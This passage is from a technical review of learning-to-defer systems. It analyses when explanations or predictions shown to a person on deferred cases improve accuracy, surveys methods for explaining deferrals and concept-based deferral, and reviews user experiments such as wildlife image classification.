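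Deferral is worthwhile because the person may have information the model lacks, but this also makes it harder to decide what to show them. Suppose a scar from an old operation looks like a tumor, and the doctor knows about the operation but the model does not. A heat map over the scar would faithfully explain the model's answer but wouldn't help her. If she were told that the model had no surgical history, she would know to trust her own knowledge, even though she would have learned nothing new about cancer.

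Bordt and von Luxburg prove that this difficulty is general. In their setting, a machine receives its own data and sends a recommendation, which can be a suggested action, a highlighted image or anything else. A person combines it with her private information and acts, and both then learn how well the action turned out. The machine has $N$ possible ways of turning its data into recommendations and must find the best one. If both sides had the same information and could see each other's options, the loss from learning would grow only with the square root of $\ln N$. With private information, it can grow with the square root of $N$, as it does when the machine has to try each way of advising separately. *Opacity*, meaning that neither side can see which options the other considered, is enough to cause the same problem. These are worst-case results, and they also identify easier conditions,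 such as when each side can learn its part independently. A system that defers and shows nothing avoids the problem, because it only has to learn how accurate the person is.

### Showing the model's answer in group C

Suppose the system does show its answer on the cases in group C, where the person is right 97% of the time and the model 85%. Assume that each case is a yes-or-no question and that the person and the model make errors independently. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. Only the person is right in 0.97 × 0.15 = 14.55% of cases, and only the model is right in 0.03 × 0.85 = 2.55%, so they disagree in 17.1%. The person is right in 85% of those disagreements.

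If she yields to the model in half of the disagreements, regardless of who is right, her accuracy falls to 91%, which cancels half the gain from deferring the group. If an explanation helps her yield more selectively, in 25% of the disagreements where she is right and 75% of those where she is wrong, she loses 3.6 points on the first and gains 1.9 on the second, ending at 95.3%. An experiment comparing the explanation with the bare prediction would find an improvement of 4.3 points, even though she would have been more accurate if she had seen neither.

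To find out when showing the answer helps, let $a$ be the share of disagreements in which she yields although she is right, and $b$ the share in which she yields when she is wrong. Compared with showing nothing, her accuracy changes by $0.0255\,b - 0.1455\,a$. This is a gain only if

$$\frac{b}{a} > \frac{0.1455}{0.0255} \approx 5.7.$$

She must be at least 5.7 times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one. Because $b$ cannot exceed 100%, she can give up at most 17.5% of her right answers in disagreements, even if she corrects every mistake the model could have corrected.

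For a person with accuracy $h$ and a model with accuracy $m$, the number on the right becomes $h(1-m)/\big((1-h)m\big)$. Its value differs greatly across the three groups from the example.

| Group | Person right | Model right | $b/a$ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 98% | 0.4 |
| B | 70% | 80% | 0.6 |
| C | 97% | 85% | 5.7 |

In A and B, even someone who yields at random ($b/a = 1$) gains from seeing the prediction, so an explanation would look useful there even if it only made people follow the model more often. The ratio required for a gain rises above 1 exactly when the person is more accurate than the model, which is also when the ideal rule defers. A good deferral rule therefore hands over the cases where indiscriminate trust in the model does harm.

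A reasonable objection to treating her accuracy as one number is that she may know which cases she is likely to get wrong. Suppose she is certain, and right, on 90 of the 100 cases, and right on 7 of the 10 she finds doubtful. If she follows the model on those 10 only, and it is right on 85% of them as well, she gets 98.5 right on average instead of 97. To do this, she needs to recognize when she is unsure and to know that the model does better on those cases, but she doesn't need an explanation.

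That second condition may fail, because errors are often correlated. A blurred image, for example, is difficult for both the person and the model. If the model were right on only 60% of her doubtful cases, following it there would lower her accuracy to 96%. In group C as a whole, both would be wrong in 0.45% of cases if their errors were independent. If both were wrong in 1.5%, with the same overall accuracies, she would have to be 9 times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one to keep her accuracy from falling. If they were never wrong together, the required ratio would still be 5. If the model were wrong whenever she was, yielding could never help. Yielding in half of the disagreements leads to 91% accuracy in all these scenarios, because it averages the two accuracies.

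### What the person brings to an explanation

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, argue that the ability to tell good predictions from bad ones has to come from the person. They distinguish between knowing what the model would answer, knowing the right answer, and knowing when the model errs. Most explanations depend only on the model. They prove that once people have seen the prediction, such an explanation cannot improve their knowledge of the right answer or of the model's errors unless those people bring some intuition about the task.

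Their example is an alien who has to sort texts by topic without understanding any human language. If "basketball" is highlighted, the alien can learn that the model associates this string with sports, but not whether the model is right to do so.

A person with relevant knowledge can notice that the model used something irrelevant, or that it treated a relevant fact as evidence for the wrong conclusion. She can also learn something new from the explanation. In one dataset of hotel reviews, for example, the word "Chicago" was a sign that a review was fake. The hotels were all in Chicago, and people who invent a stay tend to name the city but not the street. Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest adding facts about the model's errors to the explanation, such as its accuracy when it relies on "Chicago".

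They show separately that when the prediction is hidden, an explanation can help people work out what the model would have answered. This matters for deferral because a designer who withholds an unreliable prediction but leaves the heat map on the screen may reveal the prediction anyway. If so, the calculation for group C applies again.

Chen, Feng and colleagues assume in their proof that the prediction is the best the model can do with its input, which is doubtful for deferred cases. As Mozannar and Sontag's training method shows, a system trained to defer may not learn to predict well on the cases it leaves to people. Such a model could have learned useful patterns that its prediction does not reflect, and an explanation might reveal them. The person would still have to recognize which patterns matter.

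In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they guessed either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or what someone's profession was. People overrode the model because they had a strong view of their own, disagreed with how it used some feature, or saw a sign that its prediction was unreliable. The clearest sign was that the model had been wrong on both of two similar past cases. Feature attributions tended to displace people's own first impressions more than examples did.

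The person could take the deferral as a sign that the model is unreliable on that case, and private information should give her a stronger view of her own. Both would make her less likely to yield to the model. But it is not obvious that they would make her yield more selectively, as the condition for group C requires.

In this small study, participants who saw feature attributions in the income task gave up a right answer in 8 of 14 disagreements and a wrong one in 12 of 17, so they yielded 1.2 times as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The best result came from showing examples in the profession task, where participants gave up a right answer in 5 of 20 cases and adopted the model's right answer in 14 of 24, a ratio of 2.3. That made the team more accurate than either the people or the model alone, because both were right only about 60% of the time on the chosen cases.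 In group C, the same behavior would lower the person's accuracy from 97% to 94.8%. People who are right 97% of the time would probably yield less often than these participants did, but the ratio would still have to more than double for their accuracy to improve.

### Explanations that let the person check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the model's answer. In the paper's example, finding out whether a maze has a way through can take a long search, but if the model draws a path, anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Heat maps on medical images and highlighted words in film reviews usually don't allow this kind of check. The model can reach a wrong answer for a plausible reason or a right answer for a bad one, and a person who spots bad reasoning still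 has to solve the case from the beginning.

A model does not have to be accurate for this to work. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 categories, Avery with 80% accuracy and Blake with 50%. The model is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them see when it is right. They accept the correct answers and do the rest themselves, so Avery reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake 55%. This is encouraging for deferral because even a very unreliable prediction is worth showing if people can check it. In group C, a person who could check the answer would yield almost only when she was wrong, and would easily meet the 5.7 condition.

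Many deferred cases don't allow such a check. Nobody can check on the day of a pretrial hearing whether the defendant will commit another crime. Other checks can show that an answer is right but not that it is wrong. If the question is whether a contract allows sharing information with third parties, a highlighted clause can prove that it does, but a badly chosen clause doesn't prove that it doesn't. Fok and Weld make the same point about the maze, where a path that runs through a wall doesn't rule out another path. A model may also defer a case because it found no decisive evidence, and then it can give the person little to check.

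Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, the team of person and model outperformed either alone. In the other 24, explanations brought no such benefit, or the team did as well with only the prediction and its confidence. The difference is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, and nothing indicates that they did so without knowing the results.

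Guo, Ustun and Hullman disagree with Fok and Weld in principle, because an explanation can change the odds that a prediction is right without settling the matter. In the study by Chen, Liao and colleagues, the two similar cases that the model got wrong gave people a good reason to doubt the new prediction, though they did not prove it wrong. This objection is correct in general, but for a well-chosen deferred case, the odds have to change a great deal before yielding to the model is the better choice. An answer that the person can check is the most dependable way to change them that much. Fok and Weld's claim is therefore too strong as a theory of all explanations, but it is a sensible rule of thumb for showing predictions in group C.

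Verification normally requires a recommended answer. Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the exit with the shortest path. They expect that drawing only the path to the recommended exit would help little, because the path to another exit might be shorter. Drawing the shortest path to each exit would let the person compare them. This resembles guidance that gives evidence for every possible answer, and it would work without a recommendation.

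### Pointing out what the person has missed

Instead of explaining the prediction, a system can look for information that the person's decisions do not yet reflect. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proposed directing attention to facts that the model already uses well and people overlook. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, turned this idea into a formula. If $D$ is the person's decision and $V$ is some further information, the complementary value of $V$ is

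$$R_{D,V} - R_D,$$

the amount by which $V$ raises the payoff of an ideal reasoner who already knows the decision. For the bare prediction in group C this is zero, provided neither the person nor the model errs more often on one answer than on the other. The ideal reasoner would side with the person in every disagreement, with or without the prediction.

They then changed SHAP, the feature attribution method, so that it marks the features that let the prediction add to what people already know. In their experiment, 421 people estimated the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with a model's estimate. One model used two features disguised as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", which people could hardly interpret. With this model, the new markings together with ordinary SHAP reduced people's average error by 6.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for SHAP alone and 6.0 for no explanation.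 With a second model, which was about as accurate but used only the features people understood, the new markings reduced the error by 5.3 points.

Guo, Wu and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because they designed the task so that the model had information that people lacked. In group C, the person has the extra information. The model's features may contain little that she has missed, and the most useful facts may not be in its input.

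Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, trained a language model to read a radiology report beside an image model's risk score and list findings that the score does not reflect, such as an enlarged outline of the heart. Training rewards a finding only if it is in the report and would improve the best decision that someone could make from the score. The list is guidance in the form of evidence, but it is designed to complement the score. When the system defers a case and hides the score, the list should complement the person's own reading instead. Guo, Hartline and colleagues note that their method can also start from a person's first decision and look for what she overlooked, but this requires her to decide before she sees the list.

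### Choosing the person and the information together

If information changes how accurate people are, it also changes who should get the case. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, let the system choose an expert and a source of advice together, before it sees the advice. It can always choose no advice. Each pair's score is the expert's expected error with that advice, plus a fee for the expert and a fee for the advice. For each expert, the best policy finds the source that gives the lowest score, then it picks the expert with the lowest score overall.

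Suppose one doctor errs on 10% of a certain kind of case, whatever information she sees. A second errs on 14% unaided but on 6% with the patient's previous scan, and the clinic treats retrieving the scan as equivalent to 2 points of error. If both doctors charge the same, the second doctor with the scan is the better choice, because her error rate plus the penalty for retrieval is 8%. A system that chose the doctor by unaided accuracy, before considering the scan, would wrongly pick the first. For any given expert, advice is worth showing only if the expected reduction in error is larger than the penalty for obtaining it.

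Training the choice of expert and the choice of advice separately can also lead the system to select the wrong expert. Montreuil and colleagues consider one expert whose loss is 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and another whose loss is 0.20 either way. The right choice is the first expert without advice, but one natural way of multiplying the two training losses gives the first expert a score of 0.60 and the second 0.40. Lower is better, so the system selects the second. The first expert's score includes the high loss with advice, even though the system would never request that advice. Montreuil and colleagues' method avoids this by estimating the error of each pair of expert and advice directly.

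The same logic applies when the model would otherwise decide the case. In group B, the model is right on 80% of cases and the unaided person on 70%, so the ideal rule leaves these cases to the model. If a piece of evidence raised the person's accuracy to 85%, the system should defer them, provided the combined burden of retrieving the evidence and asking the person was equivalent to less than 5 percentage points of error. Across 200 cases, that would add 10 correct decisions. In group C, however, showing a prediction that people follow half the time reduces the benefit of deferring. A designer who sets the deferral rule before adding the explanation can choose the wrong rule and the wrong explanation.

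The main practical obstacle is collecting the data. Montreuil and colleagues assume that, for each training case, the system can learn how every expert would answer both without advice and with any advice it has acquired. This is easy when the experts are programs, but a doctor who has already judged a scan will remember it when it comes back with advice attached. Giacchetta and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each case to some people with the information and to others without it, but their estimates then describe the average person rather than the particular doctor on duty.

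## Computational tests: explaining a deferral, and deferring because of an explanation

A loan officer may want to know why an application came to her instead of being decided by the bank's model. Researchers have written several programs that work out the reason, and others that use an explanation to choose which cases to defer. They have tested nearly all of these programs only on stored data, so it is not known whether the officer would make better decisions with them.

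Explanations of deferrals are a little less rare than *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* suggested. It cited one paper on them, *I do not know! but why?* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2023), but members of the same group had already published three others.

### Two counterfactuals for one loan application

In an invented example, a model adds up points for each application:

- 2 points for every 1,000 euros of monthly income
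- 1 point for every year in the current job
- 1 point for an existing account with the bank
- minus 3 points for every payment missed in the past year

The model approves the loan at 8 points or more, refuses it at 4 or fewer, and defers anything in between to the loan officer. If it had to decide every case, it would approve at 6 points or more. One applicant earns 2,500 euros a month, has been in her job for three years, has no account with the bank and missed one payment. Her score is 5 + 3 − 3 = 5, so the model defers her application, though it would refuse it if it had to decide.

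A counterfactual for the prediction gives the smallest change that would reverse this leaning. If only the income can change, that is 500 euros more a month, which would raise the score to 6, but the application would still go to the officer. A counterfactual for the deferral gives the smallest change that would have let the model decide by itself. Here that is 500 euros *less* a month, which would lower the score to 4, and the model would refuse the loan.

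Both are correct, but they point in opposite directions, so an officer who confused them would misread the case. A different counterfactual for the deferral would probably help her more, namely that without the missed payment the score would be 8 and the model would have approved the loan. She can check whether the payment really was missed or a bank made an error. But a search for the smallest change won't necessarily find a counterfactual based on a fact that a person can check.

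Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, worked out how to compute counterfactuals for deferrals. Their models store a few *prototypes*, which are typical cases with known labels, and give each new case the label of the nearest one. One of their deferral rules compares $d_+$, the distance to the nearest prototype, with $d_-$, the distance to the nearest prototype that has a different label:

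$$r(x) = \frac{d_- - d_+}{d_- + d_+}.$$

A tissue sample at distance 3 from a benign prototype and 5 from a malignant one gets 2/8 = 0.25. If both distances were 4, it would get 0. The system defers when $r(x)$ is below a threshold $\theta$. The explanation is the altered case $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert x - x' \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad r(x') \ge \theta.$$

The program minimizes the sum of the changes to all features, which tends to favor changing a few and leaving the rest alone. For each prototype, it finds the smallest change that would make the model confident in that prototype's label, then keeps the smallest of these changes. Splitting the problem by prototype makes each search easy to solve exactly.

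They tested this rule and two others, one based on the distance to the model's decision boundary and one based on estimated probabilities. The data described wines, breast tumors, patients with possible liver fibrosis, and pregnancies screened for chromosomal abnormalities. To create deferrals with a known cause, they added random noise to 30% of the features and kept the cases that the system deferred only because of the noise. They counted how many of the noisy features each explanation changed. The table gives the averages for the breast tumor data, which has 30 features. The last row is for a crude alternative, which shows the most similar training case that the system would not defer.

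| Explanation | Features changed | Noisy features found |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, prototype rule | 12.7 | 99% |
| Counterfactual, boundary rule | 4.2 | 45% |
| Counterfactual, probability rule | 26.0 | 100% |
| Most similar training case | 30.0 | 100% |

An explanation can score well in the right-hand column by listing every feature. The most similar training case differs from the deferred one in all 30 features, so it includes every noisy feature without showing which ones are noisy. The 100% for the probability rule means little for the same reason. The 45% for the boundary rule may be better than it looks, because nine features were noisy and an explanation that changes only four can find at most four of them. Artelt and colleagues do not report how many of the changed features were noisy, which would have settled this.

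### Explaining a deferral rule from the outside

A hospital that buys diagnostic software may not know how its deferral rule works. Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2022), in *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*, therefore wrote a method that only needs to run the software. It has four steps:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the deferred case.
2. Run the system on each copy and record whether it defers.
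3. Fit a small decision tree that predicts these results.
4. Report the features that matter most in the tree, or compute a counterfactual from it.

The tree only approximates the deferral rule locally, so it may be wrong. It should at least predict that the system defers the original case, because otherwise the explanation taken from it is worthless. Artelt, Visser and Hammer checked this for three types of model on the same four datasets. In ten of the twelve combinations, the tree predicted the deferral at least 78% of the time. The other two combinations used the fibrosis data, which cover only 118 patients, and there the tree predicted it 31% of the time for one model and 50% for another.

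In the test with added noise, the lists of important features included between 18% and 58% of the noisy features, and the counterfactuals included between 4% and 50%. The counterfactuals usually changed a single feature. For one model on the tumor data the average was 0.52 features, so some of these explanations contained no features. This is probably because the system deferred every altered copy, and the tree learned to predict "defer" for every input. That would also explain the tree's 100% agreement with the system in that test.

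A third paper from the group, *Even if* (2022), criticizes such stand-ins because they may not capture everything the real rule does, and because even a decision tree isn't always easy to understand. It proposes showing several different *semifactuals*, which are changes to a case that would not have changed the deferral. For the loan, one would be "even with 1,000 euros more a month, this application would still have come to you." The officer then knows she needn't worry about a small mistake in the stated income.

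CLUE, a method from 2021, uses counterfactuals to explain a model's uncertainty. It looks for a similar, realistic input on which the model would be confident, and marks the parts that had to change. In an image of a handwritten digit, the marked part might be the stroke that makes a 4 look like a 9.

### How long a complete explanation has to be

A counterfactual gives one way the case could have turned out differently, but it does not list everything that led to the deferral. Fernandes and Rocha compute the smallest set of facts that guarantees the deferral, whatever the values of the other facts. In the loan example, the set consists of the income, the years in the job and the missed payment. The account isn't in the set because, with those three facts fixed, the score can only be 5 or 6.

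To find the set, their program gives each feature a yes-or-no variable for whether the explanation includes it. It then minimizes the number of included features under two conditions. The score must stay below the upper threshold when all the omitted features take their most favorable values, and above the lower threshold when they all take their least favorable values. The explanation for a case that the model decides has to meet only one such condition. For example, an applicant with an income of 6,000 euros and no missed payments scores at least 12 points, so those two facts guarantee her approval.

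Explanations of deferrals therefore tend to be longer. Fernandes and Rocha measured the average length on ten datasets, and on most of them the deferrals took more features. The differences were largest on the bigger ones:

| Task | Features available | Used to explain a decision | Used to explain a deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of forest | 54 | 20 | 44 |
| Spam or not | 57 | 28 | 44 |
| Handwritten 3 or 8 | 784 | 253 | 533 |

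The program takes less than a fifth of a second per case on average, even for the images. But a list of 44 features is of little use to a person. For one deferred image of a digit, the explanation covers more than half of the pixels, including some outside the digit. Anchors, a popular method that samples altered inputs and gives no guarantee, used only about two features to explain a deferred email, but it returned none for the deferred digits.

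These figures come from linear models, which are among the simplest models. They suggest that a short explanation of a deferral usually has to leave out conditions that mattered. A designer can accept that if the person can act on what remains, such as the missed payment. Neither the length of an explanation nor its agreement with the model measures whether the person can act on it.

### Deferral rules that people can read

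When a system uses an explanation to decide whether to defer, that explanation is also the actual reason for the deferral. In *L2loRe* (Punzi, Pellungrini and Giannotti, 2024), the system finds the nearest counterfactual for its own prediction, which is the smallest change in the facts that would have reversed it. If that change is very small, the system defers the case and shows the counterfactual as the reason. For the loan applicant, the message would be that only 500 euros a month separate a refusal from an approval.

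Punzi and colleagues report preliminary results on six datasets, with 200 test cases each. When they chose the threshold to make the model as accurate as possible on the cases it kept, its accuracy at predicting reoffending rose from 72% to 83%, but it deferred 60% of the cases. For students at risk of dropping out, accuracy rose from 78% to 89%, with 46% deferred. On two of the other datasets, the system deferred 1% of cases or fewer and gained less than half a point. Punzi and colleagues don't compare these results with an ordinary confidence threshold, so we don't know how much worse a readable rule performs, if at all.

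Pradier and colleagues' preferential mixture of experts also uses a readable rule to choose between a model and human expertise, and relies on the human expertise wherever possible.

A deferral rule can also be based on something other than uncertainty. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes IFAC, a system that rejects predictions that look discriminatory and shows the pattern that led to each rejection. In its example, a model predicts low incomes for two Black women in their thirties who work in management. IFAC rejects both predictions because the model predicts low incomes more often for such women than for other people of the same age and occupation. An expert can then examine the comparison group. In one woman's case, many of the white men in that group had more education and worked longer hours than she did, which could justify the prediction.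 In the other's, the expert would find no such justification and could override the prediction.

This explanation gives the person a specific check to make, and the result is evidence about the right answer. That makes it more promising than a message about the model's score. But the example only illustrates how an expert might use the system, and does not show that experts would make the comparison or judge it well.

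Artelt and colleagues tested explanations on noisy data in two 2022 papers. Both papers end by saying that nobody knows whether such explanations help people, and call for a user study. Fernandes and Rocha evaluated only speed and length. *Know What Not To Know* (2023) did study people working with a system that sometimes withholds its answer. On ambiguous texts, participants saw a correct label, a wrong label or no label, then rated the system's performance and credibility. None of the three versions explained why a label was missing, so the study does not show whether such explanations help.

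### Deferring a case because its explanation is poor

*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* introduces REX, a method that defers a case when the model cannot give a good explanation for its prediction. The person who decides the case receives neither the prediction nor the explanation. The reasoning is that a model can be confident and right for a bad reason, and that a persuasive explanation can lead people to accept a wrong answer.

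REX learns to score the quality of explanations from past ones that people have labelled good or poor. It bases the score on the feature attribution and two automatic measurements. *Faithfulness* measures whether the features marked as important affect the prediction and the others don't. *Stability* measures how similar the explanation stays when the software computes it again. If a new explanation scores below a threshold, REX defers the case. The people who label the explanations can also flag features they think an explanation got wrong. REX uses these flags to create extra training examples, so it can learn from fewer labels.

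*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* first tested this on five datasets with simulated ratings. An explanation counted as poor if it was among the 10% least faithful or the 10% least stable, or if it broke a rule about which features should matter. Results are given as AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen poor one. Random ranking would score 0.5. The table shows three of the five datasets and a later test with real ratings. It compares REX with two simpler methods, one that defers the cases where the model is least confident and one that defers the cases whose explanations look least like earlier ones.

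| Data | REX | Model's confidence | Unusual explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer surgery, simulated ratings | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Sleep or wake, simulated ratings | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Income, simulated ratings | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Soccer shots, real ratings | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

The 0.24 is far below 0.5, so the predictions with the highest confidence on the sleep data tended to have the worst explanations. A system that defers only when the model is unsure would show people these high-confidence predictions along with their poor explanations.

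REX's own high scores in the simulation are less impressive. It reached 0.99 on a fifth dataset, about reoffending, where an explanation broke the rule if it gave any weight to a defendant's sex or race. REX's inputs include those weights and the faithfulness and stability measurements, so it had all the information that went into the label and only had to learn how the label was computed from it.

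The test with real ratings is more informative. A model estimated the chance that a soccer shot would become a goal, using five features such as the distance to the goal and the goalkeeper's position. The researchers recruited 175 people who play and watch soccer, and collected five ratings for each of 1,050 explanations. The raters saw a diagram of the players, the estimated chance, and an arrow for each feature showing whether it raised or lowered the estimate. They rated separately how much they agreed with the prediction and how well the explanation matched the one they would have given. They flagged an average of 1.8 features in the explanations they rated as poor, and 0.7 in those they rated as good.

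REX scored 0.64 on these ratings, which is significantly better than the alternatives but still not dependable. The test was also easier than real use would be, because the researchers removed explanations on which the raters strongly disagreed. This and other exclusions left 718 of the 1,050.

The ratings are also hard to interpret, because a soccer fan may reject an explanation when either the model's reasoning or the fan's own is bad. The paper doesn't report whether the model was wrong more often on the shots with poor explanations, or whether people would have judged those shots better than the model. The ideal rule for learning to defer depends on these facts. In its limitations section, the paper acknowledges that REX does not try to make predictions more accurate, and suggests combining it with a rule that does. It is uncertain whether explanations can improve such a rule. In a test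 with a language model, giving the deferral rule highlighted words as extra input did not help.

### Models that reason in concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts the answers to a set of questions that people can understand, then uses those answers, called *concepts*, to make its final prediction. To identify the species of a bird in a photograph, the questions might be whether the bill is cone-shaped and whether the back is brown. A person who sees a wrong concept can correct it, and the model then predicts the species again.

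Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, let a concept bottleneck model defer any single concept, the final answer, or both. Each concept has its own deferral rule, trained with the kind of loss Mozannar and Sontag introduced, and a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controls the penalty for each deferral. The person may then have to answer only a few small questions before the model finishes the case.

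One example is a photograph of a Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow. The model deferred five of its 112 concepts to a person, all about parts of the bird that are hard to make out. Blades of grass partly cover its underside, its back is barely visible, and the shape of its bill is unclear. The model would have named the wrong species on its own, but it named the right one with the person's answers about those concepts, even though people's answers in this dataset are not always correct.

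The list of deferred concepts explains the deferral and directs the person's attention to what is missing. It does not give the reason those concepts were deferred, so the reader has to look at the photograph to notice the grass. The example was selected, so it doesn't show how often the deferred concepts make sense to a person.

Pugnana and colleagues measured accuracy on three datasets. One has 10,000 everyday photographs and 16 concepts that are too coarse to tell a deer from a cat. When there was no penalty for deferring, the system that could defer both concepts and final answers got 98.4% right, and the model gave the final answer in 82% of cases. Accuracy was 91.9% when the system could defer only final answers and 90.7% when it could defer only concepts. An ordinary model with deferral and no concepts got 94.7%. The deferred final answers in this test came from real people, but a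 simulated person supplied the deferred concepts and was always right, which makes the system look better than it is.

When the penalty for deferring was high ($\lambda = 0.5$), the order reversed. The concept-based system's accuracy fell to 82.9% and the ordinary one's to 87.8%. A clinic with little staff time would therefore lose about five points of accuracy by choosing the readable model. In the bird data, where the simulated person made mistakes about concepts, letting the model defer concepts brought no clear gain over letting it defer only the species.

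*DeCoDe* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses the concepts to choose who decides. A small network takes them as input and picks one of three options: the model's answer, the person's answer, or a combination of the two. For the combination, another network merges the answers, so the person never sees the model's prediction. Because the choice depends only on the concepts, a user can find out which ones tend to send a case to a person.

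Using only concepts could make the choice less accurate, since the network doesn't receive the image itself. He and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs with a simulated person who is right 70% of the time, and found that using a readable rule reduced accuracy very little. A version that used the image did slightly better when few cases went to the person, and the concept version did better when many did.

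Results on two other datasets show how much the final labels depend on the concepts. For skin lesions, the model got 81% of the concepts and 79% of the diagnoses right. For photographs of faces, it got 91% of the concepts right but only 35% of the final labels, because six concepts provide too little information to identify which of 256 classes a face belongs to. He and colleagues take the system's deferrals on the faces as a sign that it can detect when its concepts are insufficient. That may be true on average, but the rule has to treat two faces alike if they share all six concepts.

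Across all three datasets, the full system usually did better than earlier methods for learning to defer, but one earlier method was slightly ahead on the bird data when the person was very reliable and there were few deferrals. None of the datasets contains human decisions, so He and colleagues simulated the person's answers by taking the correct labels and making between 10% and 50% of them wrong. If those errors are random, the simulated person is no better on one type of bird or lesion than on another. A real dermatologist might be excellent on some lesions and poor on others. A readable rule would be most useful if it showed her which, but the system can't learn such a rule from random errors.

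## Experiments on what to tell a person about a deferred case

Experiments with real people have mostly used simpler messages than the explanations in the previous section, namely that the model deferred and what it would have answered. The experiments also test the assumption behind evaluation by replay.

### Telling people that the model deferred

Bondi and colleagues used pictures from Snapshot Serengeti, a wildlife project with motion-triggered cameras. About seven in ten pictures are empty because wind or heat triggered the camera. A model filters out the empty ones, and the system defers a picture to a person when the model's score falls within a certain range. It deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test pictures, just under 1%. The model was right on 57.7% of the deferred pictures and 97.8% of the rest. Bondi and colleagues estimate that the system would cut a month's checking from about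 300 hours to 3.

In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, 198 people recruited online each judged whether there was an animal in each of 80 deferred pictures. Each participant saw 20 pictures with no information about the model, 20 with the words "AI model deferred", 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both. The message shown with a given picture varied between participants, so that a few very hard pictures would not distort the comparison. The table shows the share of correct answers, where guessing would score 50%. The figures in the bottom row are calculated from averages reported in the paper.

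| | Without deferral status | With deferral status |
|---|---|---|
| Without prediction | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| With prediction | about 56% | about 59% |

The deferral status raised accuracy by 3 points on average, and the gain did not differ significantly between the two rows. Bondi and colleagues think that participants expected a deferred picture to be difficult and concentrated harder. This is plausible because the animal may be a speck on the horizon that is easy to miss at first glance. But the researchers did not measure how long people looked, so their explanation remains a guess. Two specialists who work with the Serengeti pictures took the same test, and both did better when told the deferral status.

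However, judging a picture without a message was not quite the same as working alone, because the participants did not know that the model had deferred all 80 pictures. Someone who sees "AI model deferred" beside some pictures may assume that the others are easier and look at them less carefully. Part of the 3.5-point difference in the top row could therefore come from participants judging the pictures without a message less accurately than they would have alone.

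The effect on the whole system's accuracy depends on the share of cases it defers. At a deferral rate of 1%, a 3.5-point gain in accuracy on the deferred pictures raises overall accuracy by only 0.035 points. If a clinic's software deferred 40% of scans and the effect were the same, overall accuracy would rise by 1.4 points.

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found no clear benefit from telling people that the AI had deferred a case. Their 196 participants identified objects such as bears and boats in pictures distorted by visual noise. The system used learning to defer, trained on other people's earlier answers. One group received 20 deferred pictures and was told that the AI had deferred them. A second received 20 deferred pictures without being told, and a third received 20 pictures drawn at random from the whole test set.

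People who knew about the deferral got 84.5% of the pictures right, those who didn't know got 83.7%, and those given random pictures got 67.1%. The model alone would have got 60% of the deferred pictures right. Over the whole test set, the team got 80.0% right and the model alone 75.8%, so the team achieved complementary performance. These figures imply that the system deferred about a sixth of the pictures.

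The large difference between 67% and 84% comes from which pictures people received. Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of it to self-confidence, because both groups with deferred pictures rated their ability higher (about 5.3 on a seven-point scale, against 4.6). But participants gave these ratings after the task, and pictures that suit people would raise both their accuracy and their confidence even if confidence had no effect on accuracy.

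Only the difference between 84.5% and 83.7% measures the effect of the deferral status. With about 65 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 5, so the experiment is compatible with the gain that Bondi and colleagues found and also with no effect. There is also reason to expect less benefit in this experiment, because the system picked pictures that people are good at, and a participant who took the deferral as a warning of difficulty would have been misled.

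### Adding the model's prediction

In the wildlife experiment, the prediction lowered accuracy the most when it was wrong and appeared without the deferral status. Participants then got 41.9% of the pictures right, which is worse than guessing, compared with 50.6% when they saw no message. A correct prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 points.

Bondi and colleagues explain this asymmetry by noting that people and the model tend to err on the same pictures. On pictures the model got right, 69.6% of participants' answers already agreed with it before they saw its prediction, leaving few for the prediction to correct. On pictures it got wrong, only 44.9% agreed, so the prediction could mislead more people. People also followed the prediction more when they were unsure. Seeing it increased their agreement with the model by 11.6 percentage points when their confidence was low and by 4.5 points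 when it was high.

The theory of group C (the cases on which the person is more accurate than the model) gives a condition for a gain, which these figures do not meet. When the model was wrong, seeing its prediction made people lose 17% of the right answers they would otherwise have given (8.7 points out of 50.6). When the model was right, seeing its prediction corrected 15% of their mistakes (5.1 points out of 33.8). People were therefore 0.9 times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one. To gain from the prediction on these pictures, they would have had to be more than 1.5 times as likely.

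Shared errors explain only a small part of that requirement. Participants were right on 58.4% of the pictures and the model on 50%, so even if their errors had been independent, the ratio would have had to exceed 1.4.

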